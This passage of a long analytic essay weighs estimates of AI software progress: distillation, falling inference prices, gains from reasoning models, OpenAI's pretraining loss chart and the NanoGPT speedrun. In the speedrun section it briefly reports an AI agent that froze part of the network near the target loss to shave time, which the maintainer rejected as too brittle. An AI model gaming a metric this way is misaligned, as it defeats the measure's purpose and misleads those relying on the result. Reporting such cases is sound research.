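| One regression on compute and release date | 20 |
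| Lines on a graph (median) | 10 |

Estimating k from all models probably makes it too high, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods. An overestimated k lowers the measured gain. The regression also has trouble separating compute from time, but it gives the highest figure in the table. The lines on a graph range from 2-fold to 400-fold.

The paper considers those lines unreliable and puts them in an appendix. Scher objected that the preferred method also depends on very little data, since only 12 models determine k. Both criticisms are fair, so the spread from 2.7-fold to 20-fold is a better guide to the uncertainty than the interval around any one estimate. All of these calculations hold k constant across years, so they cannot detect a gain that grows with compute.

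Epoch AI's most recent overall figure is Anson Ho's February 2026 guess of 10-fold a year, which covers both pretraining and post-training. *AI software progress*, Epoch AI's running list of its work on the subject, included no newer estimate as of late November 2026.

### Learning from a larger model

Distillation means training a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". An early example is DistilBERT, a smaller version of Google's language model BERT. Epoch AI reports that DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with only 3% of the training compute, which looks like a more than 30-fold gain in training efficiency.

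But someone had to train BERT first. If that took 100 units of compute, DistilBERT took 3 more, plus whatever BERT used to produce the outputs DistilBERT was trained on. The total is at least 103 units, so creating the first DistilBERT took more compute than creating BERT. The usual count includes only DistilBERT's 3 units. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) calls this the "distillation loophole" in rules based on training compute.

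Machine-written training text causes a similar problem. Generating it for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining the model, according to Epoch AI, and GPT-4o, the stronger model that wrote it, also took compute to train. Epoch AI's estimates, which both Scher and the Rosetta Stone study relied on, leave out the compute used to generate such data.

The amount of compute that distillation saves depends heavily on the test. DeepSeek trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on the outputs of its own reasoning model, R1. This cut the pretraining compute needed to reach a given score several-fold on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and at least a hundredfold on MATH, a set of competition problems. Epoch AI thinks a several-fold saving is plausible across a broad range of abilities, but calls the evidence patchy.

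Small students also fall much further behind their teacher in some abilities than in others. R1 scored 97.3% on MATH and 79.8% on AIME, a harder mathematics contest. A student with 1.5 billion parameters scored 83.9% on MATH but only 28.9% on AIME. Judging a student by a benchmark it does well on can therefore overestimate what it has learned.

The Rosetta Stone study left out distilled models in its main analysis. Including them changed the estimate only slightly, to about 5-fold a year. This is only weak evidence that distillation matters little, because companies often don't say whether they used it. Epoch AI suspects, for example, that o3 learned partly from GPT-4.5.

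Scher argued against leaving such models out, since developers will normally use existing models to train new ones. That is reasonable when predicting how soon others will match a current system, but it doesn't apply to 2017, when developers had no GPT-4 to learn from. Epoch AI points out that distillation lowers the compute needed to match an existing model but doesn't let a company surpass its best teacher model with the same compute.

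### Unreliable scores and missing compute figures

Developers can also train models specifically for popular benchmarks, much as dataset makers choose text filters by their effect on test scores. When they do, the line on the graph falls faster than the training compute needed to reach the same general ability.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested for this by estimating capabilities once from recent benchmarks that AI companies had reported in their own publications and once from benchmarks they had not reported. The estimates from the reported benchmarks were 0.12 units higher, or about a fifth of a year's progress. The difference was not statistically significant, but the test used only 19 benchmarks and could easily have missed a moderate effect.

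Missing compute figures also distort the lines. OpenAI's o1 reached Grok 3's level before Grok 3 did, and plausibly with less compute, but Scher had no good compute estimate for it. Including o1 could have made the line start lower and fall more slowly. GPT-4 is the first model in Scher's data at every threshold up to 20, but weaker models trained with less compute had probably passed the lowest thresholds earlier. Those models lacked either a score or a compute figure.

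Even random errors in the estimates do not cancel out, because the method keeps whichever model appears to have used the least compute and so favors models whose compute is underestimated. An early version of Scher's analysis gave a rate of about 200-fold a year because the database had wrong figures for a few models. Missing data can also hide progress, since the most efficient models may belong to companies that publish nothing about their training.

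### The price of using a model

People often cite falling prices as evidence of the same progress. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* reports that answering a GPQA Diamond question at 75% accuracy cost $0.30 in January 2025 and $0.0004 a year and a half later, a 750-fold drop. But the decline has slowed. Across five benchmarks, prices fell by 66% a quarter at first (about 75-fold a year) and by 32% a quarter two years later (under 5-fold a year).

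These are prices for running a finished model. Roughly,

price of an answer = tokens × FLOP per token × price of a FLOP × markup

This formula leaves out the compute used to train the model, although a company may set its markup to recover some of the training cost.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to separate the terms. They multiplied the number of tokens that each model used on a benchmark by the lowest available token prices from April 2024 to November 2025. The cost of reaching a given score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year. They then looked only at open-weight models, whose markup should be small because any company can run them and compete on price. After they also removed the effect of cheaper hardware, the cost still fell about 3-fold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms, broadly defined to include data and distillation. Over the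 same period, running the newest frontier models on these benchmarks became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, because the models were larger or wrote more tokens.

The remaining 3-fold decline is in the compute needed to run a model, which developers can reduce by using more compute in training. They can train a small model on far more text than would be efficient if the only aim were to minimize training compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites an estimate that running a model takes a tenth of the compute if its developer uses 10 to 100 times more in training. The price of an answer could then fall tenfold while the training compute needed for the same score rises.

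The two measures can also diverge in the other direction. In Scher's comparison, Qwen3-30B-A3B took far less compute to train than Qwen2.5-72B but cost more to run, because it wrote many more tokens for each answer.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists the 3-fold figure from prices beside Ho and colleagues' nearly identical rate for pretraining. Tadepalli takes the match as a sign that the two kinds of measurement agree, and combines them to study whether AI systems could speed up their own research. Prices deserve a large weight in that study, because the number of AI systems a company can run as researchers depends on the cost of running each one. But the match does little to confirm how fast training became more efficient, since a developer can lower the cost of running a model by spending more on training, or the reverse.

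## Reasoning models and the capabilities of 2025

Reasoning models use more compute on each answer and can match models that had far more pretraining. OpenAI released an early version of the first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. By the end of 2025, the leading models on the Epoch Capabilities Index were all reasoning models.

These models could do much more than predict text well. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2*, published in December 2025, GPT-5.2 correctly answered 92.4% of GPQA Diamond questions and every AIME 2025 problem, both without tools. On FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, it solved 40.3% of the first three tiers and 14.6% of the hardest tier. Any account of what "2025 capabilities" would have required in 2017 has to cover results like these.

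### Training on answers that a program can check

Reasoning training starts with a pretrained model and a large set of problems whose answers a program can check, such as a number or code that must pass tests. The model writes several attempts at each problem, each with a chain of thought that works through the problem in steps. The program marks each attempt right or wrong, and training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the successful attempts more likely. This is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. After many rounds, the model more often does things that lead to right answers, such as checking a step or starting again when an approach fails.

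The trained model can also generate more reasoning tokens for a hard question. An answer with 20 times as many tokens takes roughly 20 times the compute.

A multiplier on pretraining compute misses much of this. Writing out a chain of thought doesn't lower the pretraining loss, and the compute used for each answer doesn't count as training compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists reinforcement learning among the changes that researchers can't really express as efficiency. That seems too strong for tasks on which ordinary models were already improving, because researchers can still estimate how much larger an ordinary model would have to be to do as well. The claim is more convincing for the hardest FrontierMath problems, because if ordinary models solve almost none of them at any size, researchers have no trend on which to base that estimate.

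### Post-training before o1

Developers had been improving finished models for years before o1. Davidson and colleagues analyzed 14 examples in 2023, using other researchers' published results. Most were worth more than a 5-fold increase in training compute on the relevant benchmark, and some were worth more than 20-fold. These are a few of them:

| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of pretraining | Compute per answer |
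|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to think step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Teaching it to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Picking the best of 100 attempts with a trained checker | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Further training on clean technical text, then a vote among many attempts | Over 2,000 on two mathematics benchmarks, over 6 on two science benchmarks | 10% | Over 64 times (mathematics), over 16 times (science) |

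Many of the gains are lower bounds because of how Davidson and colleagues calculated them. Toolformer, the tool-using model in the table, did better than GPT-3, which had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain was at least 20-fold.

Multiplying the rows together would make little sense, because the methods overlap and each figure applies to particular tests. The table already includes most of the parts of a reasoning model: written-out steps, many attempts and a way to tell good attempts from bad ones. Reasoning models added large-scale training on the model's own successful attempts.

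### A tenfold gain in science and mathematics

Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the size of this step in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025). They fitted an S-shaped curve of benchmark score against pretraining compute for OpenAI's GPT models, then used it to find the amount of compute that matched a reasoning model's score. They divided this figure by the training compute of the reasoning model's non-reasoning counterpart to get the gain.

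o1 at its high setting showed a gain of about 9-fold on GPQA Diamond over GPT-4o, its likely predecessor. Ho and Berg repeated the calculation on the hardest level of MATH and a mock version of AIME, and also compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The results for the Claude models ranged from no gain to about 100-fold, with a central estimate of 10-fold, broadly similar to the results for OpenAI's models.

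Ho and Berg think reasoning was plausibly a bigger improvement than the Transformer, at least on these benchmarks, but this depends on which estimate of the Transformer's gain one accepts. A tenfold gain is close to the 9.6-fold gain that Ho and colleagues calculated for the Transformer in a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, but far below the 352-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues got by extending the LSTM's scaling curve.

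Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, which let Ho and Berg separate the two parts of the gain. About half came from the training and half from the longer thinking. Because the parts multiply, a total gain of 10 times means roughly 3.2 times from each. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor even without extended thinking, and extended thinking multiplied that number by another 10 to 20. The full gain therefore came with 20 to 60 times as many tokens per answer, and a compute-equivalent gain in training doesn't include the extra compute needed to generate them.

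The estimate has other problems. As in the comparison of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, some of the improvement along the curve came from better methods rather than more compute, so the true gain may be larger. The pairs are also partly guesses, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet may differ from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in more than its reasoning training. And no one could carry out a run with the compute at the far end of the curve, because, as Ho and Berg point out, there isn't enough text for pretraining many orders of magnitude beyond the largest existing runs.

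The method also stops working near a benchmark's maximum score. An S-curve approaches 100% without reaching it, so GPT-5.2's perfect score on AIME corresponds to infinite compute.

The gain varies widely by task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain with its largest thinking budget was four times as large on the mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. Ho and Berg also compared ordinary and reasoning models on every benchmark in Epoch AI's collection with scores for both. The reasoning models did essentially no better on about a tenth of these benchmarks, but more than five percentage points better on most of the others. Reasoning barely helped with guessing where a photograph was taken or with one creative writing test. A tenth probably understates the share of real work that gained little, because benchmarks tend to have answers that are easy to check, and this training suits tasks with such answers best.

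### OpenAI's record of its own pretraining

Benchmark scores reflect both pretraining and everything that comes after it. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published by OpenAI in November 2026 and written by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, isolates pretraining. It plots the loss of OpenAI's base models, which have only been pretrained, from GPT-3.5 onward. OpenAI measured them all on the same text, taken from its own codebase and kept out of training.

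Pachocki gives three approximate values in words. The table converts each loss L into e^(−L), the typical probability (a geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct next token. It also includes a value that Microsoft published for one of its models, measured on the same test text with the same tokenizer.

| Base model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
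| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 | 0.819 | 44% |
| An unnamed OpenAI model | 0.76 | 47% |

The last model is the one that, according to Pachocki, began solving open problems in mathematics.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, notes that the chart shows little difference in loss between GPT-4, from March 2023, and GPT-5.2, from December 2025. GPT-4.5 was an exception, which he attributes to its larger size. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, fitted two connected lines to the series and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, about seven times as fast.

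Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Epoch AI's scores fit this well. Its index puts GPT-4 at 125.8 and the November 2024 version of GPT-4o at 129.8, a rise of only 4 points in 20 months. The full version of o1, released four weeks after that GPT-4o, scored 142.3, and GPT-5.2 later reached 152.0. OpenAI's models gained 26 points in total while their pretraining loss barely moved, so a study that measured only loss would have missed almost all of this progress.

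Pretraining methods may still have improved during the flat stretch, because a company can use better methods to make a model smaller and cheaper to run instead of more capable, which leaves the loss unchanged. If Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.05 applied to this test, a threefold software gain each year would by itself lower the loss by roughly 5% a year, or nearly 0.05 from GPT-4's level. The line that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted to those years falls less than half that fast. Either pretraining methods improved more slowly at OpenAI than Ho and colleagues' estimate implies, or OpenAI used much of the gain for something other than lowering the loss. Outsiders can't tell which without knowing the models' sizes and training compute.

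Pretraining still had room to improve during the early rise in capability without a lower loss, since the loss fell sharply in 2026. OpenAI attributes that fall mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and in smaller part to AI automating its research. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) describes pretraining as giving a model knowledge and post-training as letting it use that knowledge. On this view, a better base model makes later reasoning training more valuable, so it may not be possible to divide the credit cleanly between the two.

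### What could have distorted the curve

A change of tokenizer may have flattened the chart. OpenAI used one tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and another from GPT-4o onward, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the series may not correct for this. Loss is averaged per token, so if a new tokenizer splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each token carries more information, and a model that predicts the code as well as before will have a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91. A real improvement of that size would then look like no change. Measuring loss per byte of text would avoid the problem. The tokenizer change can't explain the whole pattern, though, because it affects the comparison of GPT-4 with later models, not the flat stretch among the later models.

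The test text is also narrow. It all comes from OpenAI's own code, and OpenAI acknowledges that the sample is small. A model could improve at biology or law without getting much better at predicting that code. OpenAI also warns that code would be a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what they were trained on. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape may be an artifact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

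Others object to using loss as a general measure of ability. According to the news site PYMNTS, Google DeepMind researchers say a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate, and Microsoft's AI chief says scores from different companies aren't directly comparable. Microsoft could compare MAI-2 with OpenAI's models only because OpenAI gave it access to the test text. These objections matter less for a series of models from one company, but they make it hard to know whether the flat stretch was typical of the industry.

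Turning the losses into a compute multiplier is harder still. OpenAI doesn't know the floor for this code. Suppose that the loss above the floor follows a power law in compute with exponent α. The increase in effective compute between two losses L₁ and L₂ is then

((L₁ − floor) / (L₂ − floor))^(1/α)

With α = 0.154, the exponent Hoffmann and colleagues found for other text, the drop from 0.91 to 0.76 would represent a 10-fold increase if the floor were 0.4, 19-fold if it were 0.5, and 73-fold if it were 0.6. The true exponent for this code could also be quite different.

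Even a reliable figure would combine the effects of better methods and larger training runs. Separating the two requires each model's training compute, which OpenAI hasn't published. Raschka asks for the same chart with training FLOP in place of dates, which would do more to settle the rate of software progress at the frontier than further benchmark comparisons.

### A smaller training run that beat a larger one

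GPT-5 gives a more direct comparison, because it was probably the first main GPT model to use less training compute than the one before it. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to OpenAI shifting its effort from pretraining to post-training. Until recently, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. With reasoning methods, scaling up post-training became at least as useful as scaling up pretraining by the same factor, and took far less compute.

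Epoch AI illustrates the saving with round numbers. If GPT-4.5 cost about $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train, the new methods could reach the same performance with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. That would cut the total from $202 million to $22 million, a little over 9-fold. GPT-5 went well beyond GPT-4.5's performance, scoring 150.0 on the Epoch Capabilities Index against 137.2.

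The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data, and it depends on the benchmark. The comparison between the two models supports the claim that post-training could outweigh a large difference in pretraining more strongly than it supports any particular multiplier. It also covers only the final training runs, leaving out the research that led to them. OpenAI's total spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so finding the more efficient recipe took many experiments.

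OpenAI could presumably have made a better model by giving GPT-4.5 the same treatment. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't do so because it lacked the time, the experimental compute and the right training problems, and was under pressure from competitors.

Progress after 2024 was fast partly because reasoning training started with so little compute. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* describes a tenfold jump in reasoning compute between o1 and o3. If reasoning compute kept growing tenfold every few months, it would match the largest training runs within about a year, and could then grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year. Epoch AI's estimates for xAI's Grok 4 suggest that reasoning training was already catching up in mid-2025, with a range for its compute that runs from a tenth of the compute used for pretraining to an equal amount. The early tenfold rate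 therefore shouldn't be compounded over eight years.

### The acceleration of 2024

The same shift may be visible across the industry. Epoch AI extended its Capabilities Index back to December 2021 and fitted two connected lines to the record scores through December 2025. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterward, a 1.85-fold speedup (90% interval: 1.3 to 3.1). The length of the tasks AI models can complete, which METR measures by how long they take a person, showed a 40% acceleration in October 2024.

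Epoch AI notes that the break roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, though the 90% interval for its date (March 2023 to August 2024) ends before the first version of o1 came out in September 2024. The two fitted lines have to meet at the break, so the fit can't show a sudden jump. A jump in late 2024 may therefore appear as a steeper climb that began some months earlier.

Two lines fit the data better than one straight line in about 80–90% of resampled datasets, depending on the criterion. But only 17 models set records in those four years, and Epoch AI didn't test a curve that steepens gradually. The evidence is fairly good for faster progress but weaker for a distinct break and for reasoning as its only cause. Larger training runs and better data also raise the index.

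### Whether it would have worked on the models of 2017

Reinforcement learning was already well established in 2017, and AlphaGo had used it to master Go. The idea of rewarding a program for checkable success therefore predates large language models, which added a reasonable chance of success at the start of training.

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model sometimes does. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

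1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model succeeds on 10% of its attempts at a problem, 16 attempts have an 81% chance of producing at least one success. At a success rate of 0.01%, that chance falls to 0.16%, and nearly all the compute goes into attempts that teach the model nothing about how to succeed.

Early language models would have been close to the second case on most of the relevant tasks. METR estimates how long a task, measured by the time it takes a person, a model can complete half the time. Epoch AI lists METR's results as about 2 seconds for GPT-2, about 9 seconds for GPT-3, 5 minutes for GPT-4 and more than 2 hours for GPT-5. GPT-2 had already used about 240 times as much training compute as the original Transformer.

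OpenAI's history supports the same conclusion. Pachocki writes that GPT-4's ability to use a chain of thought productively motivated OpenAI to train reasoning models later. Davidson and colleagues likewise found that improvements after pretraining often work only in sufficiently large models, and that thinking step by step usually helps larger models more.

Forethought thinks the gain from reasoning training probably grows with scale, but finds the evidence suggestive rather than conclusive. It cites work in which small models trained with verifiable rewards stopped improving far below the level of larger ones, or failed to learn a wide enough range of behavior. Nobody has published a curve of the gain against training compute. Such a curve would be hard to produce because reasoning training comes last, so its effect depends on every earlier choice of data and method. Researchers also have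 no agreed way to measure how well reasoning training carries over to unfamiliar problems, which may be much of its value.

However, a developer can start with easy problems and move to harder ones as the model improves, or first train the model on human-written worked solutions. Small models can also reason surprisingly well. A model with only 1.5 billion parameters, trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1, did well on MATH. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI's o4-mini, which outscored GPT-4.5 on Epoch's index, uses only 10 to 30 billion parameters per token.

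These models have few parameters but had a great deal of training. DeepSeek's student comes from a family whose largest model was trained on 18 trillion tokens, according to Epoch AI. If the 1.5-billion-parameter version was trained on as many, its pretraining took about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, about 20,000 times as much as the original Transformer. It also learned its reasoning from a much larger model. Its score therefore shows that a small network can have these skills, but not that a small training run could have produced them on its own.

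Reasoning training on a typical language model of 2017 would probably have produced narrow skills, perhaps in arithmetic or simple puzzles, and nothing like GPT-5. With 2025's data, a small model might reach a useful success rate much sooner, because it would learn the basics early from a training set full of mathematics. No experiment has found the point at which this happens.

The tenfold gain should therefore be applied only to models of about the scale at which Ho and Berg measured it. Applying it to a model as small as those of 2017 would almost certainly overstate what reasoning could do. Developers with only the methods of 2017 would need roughly ten times more compute to match an early reasoning model on science and mathematics, on top of whatever they needed to match its pretraining. They might not be able to do the hardest tasks of late 2025 with any amount of compute.

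Even with the methods behind reasoning models, a developer in 2017 would have needed large amounts of compute. Epoch AI estimates that turning DeepSeek-V3 into R1 took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, which is less than a fifth of the compute used to train the base model but about twice what OpenAI used to train GPT-3. The developer would also have had to train the base model first and run every long answer on 2017 chips.

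## Repeating an old result with new methods

Nobody has trained a reasoning model on 2017 chips, but people have used newer methods to reach older, easier targets again. Hernandez and Brown, for example, retrained later image networks to AlexNet's accuracy. Reruns like this measure gains that would otherwise have to be extrapolated from a trend. The best-documented rerun for language models is a public contest.

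### The NanoGPT speedrun

In early 2024, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published code for training a copy of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. Training took 45 minutes on eight H100 chips to reach a loss of 3.28 on held-out text from FineWeb. In the NanoGPT speedrun, which started that May, contributors try to reach the same loss on the same hardware in less time. They can change the architecture, optimizer, training settings and software, but the main track limits the model to about 124 million active parameters per token.

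| Date | Time to reach the target | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | 1 |
| January 2025 | 3 minutes | 15 |
| Late 2025 | 2 minutes 20 seconds | 19 |
| April 2026 | 82 seconds | 33 |
| October 2026 | 39.9 seconds | 68 |
| 28 October 2026 | 6.7 seconds | 403 |

The record hardly moved in the first half of 2025, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, and then started falling again. METR (2026) counted 82 records by April 2026. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026), which describes the 6.7-second run, puts the total at nearly 100 by late October. That last record works very differently from the others, so it is discussed separately below.

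In March 2026 the speedup stood at 31-fold after 22 months, or about 6.5-fold a year. Most of it came from catching up with existing work, so the yearly rate overstates how fast contributors invented new techniques. METR (2026) sorted the first 77 records by where the main idea came from. Techniques copied directly from papers or software libraries gave a 6.7-fold speedup, adaptations of existing work gave 3.0-fold, and new inventions gave 1.6-fold. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, the Muon optimizer, compared with about a third of the later records.

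Few of the gains needed a deep idea. METR attributes about 21-fold of the 31-fold speedup to changes it rates as shallow or moderate, which leaves a factor of about 1.5 for harder changes. Switching to FlexAttention, a newly released tool for programming attention efficiently, made training 30% faster and set one of the records.

### What kind of changes they were

Hans Gundlach, one of the researchers behind the LSTM experiments, also divided the records by type. For *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), Gundlach had the AI model Claude assign each record to one category, such as architecture, optimizer or systems. Architecture contributed the most. This category covers changes within the Transformer, such as new activation functions and "skip connections" that carry information past some of the layers, but nothing as large as the switch from LSTMs.

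Brunborg's list of records since January 2025 shows how much time individual changes saved. Among the architectural changes, Bigram Hash Embedding, which gives the model extra information about pairs of neighboring tokens, cut the time by 5.3%. METR traces it partly to an idea from 2017. Paired Head Attention, a new form of attention, saved 3.1%. A change to how the optimizer shrinks parameters saved 1.3%, and a newer version of PyTorch, the software library the contest's code uses, saved 2.4%.

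The division is approximate. Many records combined several changes, but Gundlach gave each record one label, so an "architecture" record could also include a better optimizer. Gundlach spot-checked Claude's choices and found them fair, but calls the process inherently subjective.

### Less time or fewer operations

A training run can finish sooner without using fewer FLOP, for example if its chips spend less time waiting for data or use less precise numbers, which they can process faster. A compute-equivalent gain doesn't include these time savings, so a speedup measured in seconds could greatly overstate the gain.

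In the speedrun, the two measures were close. Gundlach had AI models estimate the number of tokens and FLOP behind each record, and found that savings other than fewer FLOP contributed only about 1.1-fold over the whole contest. This estimate may be slightly low, because about fifteen of the records on Brunborg's list between July 2025 and March 2026 seem to be purely software improvements, such as faster communication between chips, and their combined savings are nearly 1.2-fold. Other changes may have cancelled part of this by using the chips less efficiently. Either way, most of the 31-fold speedup came from doing less arithmetic.

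One reason is that Karpathy's 2024 code already ran efficiently. For the years before the contest, Gundlach compared the cost of training the largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, which was an estimated $43,000 to $50,000 in 2019 and $672 when Karpathy reproduced it in 2024. Hardware had become about 10 times cheaper per FLOP, and the new run used about a third of the FLOP. Together, these changes would lower the cost to between $1,430 and $1,670, so running the chips more efficiently accounts for the remaining factor of 2.1 to 2.5. Gundlach warns that some of the inputs could be off by a factor of four, in which case the remaining factor may be close to 1.

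According to METR, Parker Whitfill's estimate for the same history is much larger, a 707-fold speedup on fixed hardware since GPT-2, although he and Gundlach agree that FLOP efficiency improved by about 1.6-fold to 1.7-fold a year. That is roughly 27-fold to 41-fold over seven years, so faster use of the hardware would have to account for the remaining factor of about 17 to 26.

This is hard to reconcile with what developers report about large training runs. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* lists what share of their chips' rated speed these runs achieved. The share was 30% for Megatron-LM in 2019, 46% for Google's PaLM in 2022 and 39% for Llama 4 in 2025, and the best run on the list reached only 55%. Part of the disagreement is probably about what to count. A chip has a higher rated speed for 16-bit numbers than for 32-bit ones, so a developer who switches to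 16-bit can train much faster while the percentage stays the same. Whitfill's figure includes that kind of gain. Gundlach adds that developers need many of these software improvements to train very large models at all, which no comparison of small runs would capture.

### The rate since 2019

The speedrun's gain in FLOP efficiency averages 1.61-fold a year when spread over the seven years from GPT-2 to 2026. Gundlach notes that this is close to the result of the LSTM experiments at 10¹⁸ FLOP, where the 155-fold gain averages 1.58-fold a year if spread over 2012 to 2023.

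The match is less impressive than it looks, because most of the 155-fold gain came from switching to the Transformer, and the speedrun already started with a Transformer. From 2019 to 2023, the only years both studies cover, the LSTM experiments imply a 2.85-fold gain, while the speedrun's average rate implies 6.77-fold. Gundlach suggests that the speedrun's methods may be over-optimized for its target or may not work on larger models, but also thinks the earlier experiments probably missed some improvements.

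The speedrun keeps the training text fixed, so it excludes gains from better data. Karpathy's 2024 copy of the smallest GPT-2 matched the original on HellaSwag after fewer than 10 billion tokens, whereas the original had probably processed about 100 billion. Including this tenfold saving would raise Gundlach's total to about 300-fold, or roughly 2.2-fold a year. But OpenAI had gone through the same text many times and probably trained its model for longer than was efficient. Gundlach suspects that better text alone, with the amount held fixed, would give only a 2-fold to 4-fold gain. Training on educational pages, as Karpathy did, may also help particularly on HellaSwag.

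In January 2026, Karpathy reported beating the larger GPT-2's average score on 22 tests after three hours of training on eight H100s, for about $73 (quoted in Willison 2026). OpenAI's original run had taken a week on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips and would have cost about $43,000 at the prices of the time. The cost fell about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year. If Gundlach's tenfold figure for cheaper hardware also applies here, better methods, better data and fuller use of the chips would account for the remaining factor of about 60, which averages 1.8-fold a year.

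All of these rates are well below Ho and colleagues' threefold estimate, as are the rates that Patel and Han measured. Both sets of rates come from small models that start with the Transformer.

### The work behind each percent

The contest is also a rare chance to measure how much human effort it takes to improve methods. METR interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records. These records took them about 140 hours and together cut the training time by 9.8%, which works out to about 14 hours per percent. METR also had an AI model estimate the hours behind every record from its code and discussion. METR then corrected those estimates upward to match the interviews and arrived at about 16 hours per percent, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

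At that rate, halving the training time takes about 1,100 hours, a little over half a year of full-time work for one person. METR estimates that all 82 records took 1,650 hours, or about $250,000.

The contributors spent most of this time on ideas that failed. One tinkered for about 20 hours before a single record showed any promise, while a late record took 10 minutes. One contributor told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute." Each had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing, and they usually experimented on one chip before renting a full machine.

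Sixteen hours is probably too low. One of the two had also spent around 500 hours over the year thinking about ideas and discussing them, which the estimate leaves out. Adding those hours, from just one of 38 contributors, would raise METR's total by 30%. METR also didn't count the research behind imported ideas. The first 18 or so records cost only about $200 per percent because they mostly used existing techniques, and other people had already done the expensive research. METR estimates that an original change took about eight times as much work per percent as a copied one.

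Surprisingly, improvements did not become more expensive as the record fell from 3 minutes to about 1.5. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. The early records are more relevant to someone in 2017, whose costs would have included inventing the improvements behind them.

### Gains that fit only the target

The Muon optimizer is the best evidence that a method from the speedrun can work in large models. Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese models, were both trained with it. This shows that Muon is useful at that scale, but not that it saves the same share of compute as it does in a model with 124 million parameters.

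Some of the other methods also work on somewhat larger models. The contest has a second track, which starts from a GPT-2 model with 350 million parameters and has a target loss of 2.92, and Gundlach found similar gains there. Training curves for a model with 1.5 billion parameters show only slightly smaller gains. But even the largest of these models is tiny by current standards, and the contest can't detect improvements that help only in larger runs, such as the Chinchilla rule. Keller Jordan, who founded the speedrun, has also said that some of its methods probably won't work at scale.

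Repeatedly optimizing for one number also rewards changes that have little value elsewhere. When METR had AI agents work on the March 2026 code, one froze part of the network once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target, which saved time in the last few steps. The contest's maintainer judged this too brittle to accept. But accepted records also include some narrow changes. One adjusted a software limit to suit the lengths of FineWeb's documents, and another ruled out impossible continuations of a token during the final test.

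A separate track avoids some of these problems by counting training steps instead of seconds. Contributors to that track can change only the optimizer, the training schedules, the starting parameters and some other settings. Prime Intellect, an AI company, has run autonomous agents on it.

Brunborg's 6.7-second run is the most extreme case. While the graphics chips train the model, the machine's ordinary processors, which had been mostly idle, build a table of the tokens that follow each n-gram (a sequence of n tokens) in a large body of text. The model receives the most common next tokens as hints and learns how much weight to give them. This cut the record by 83%, slightly more than all the other records since January 2025 combined.

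The table covers 37 billion tokens, so the run uses far more text than the model trains on. Web pages often repeat one another, and some passages in the test text, including parts of *Moby-Dick* and *The Merchant of Venice*, also appear in the table. On a few such passages, a model without hints has a loss of 3.4 to 4.6, compared with 0.03 to 0.19 for Brunborg's model. Most of the gain, though, comes from more ordinary repeated phrases.

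This is a clever and legitimate way to predict web text, but the 403-fold total is a poor estimate of software progress. Much of the last step came from looking up predictions in a table instead of learning to make them. The network inside the system trained for only a few seconds, and it would probably do much worse than the 45-minute model on anything the table doesn't cover. The 31-fold figure from March is more useful for comparing training methods, though it also includes some tuning to the target.

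### GPT-3 with the methods of early 2024

GPT-2 is cheap enough for hobbyists to retrain, but GPT-3 was much more expensive to train. OpenAI used 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, running 10,000 of Nvidia's V100 chips for 14.8 days. According to an estimate from early 2024, OpenAI would by then have needed 170 times less compute and 414 times less hardware to pretrain a model of similar ability.

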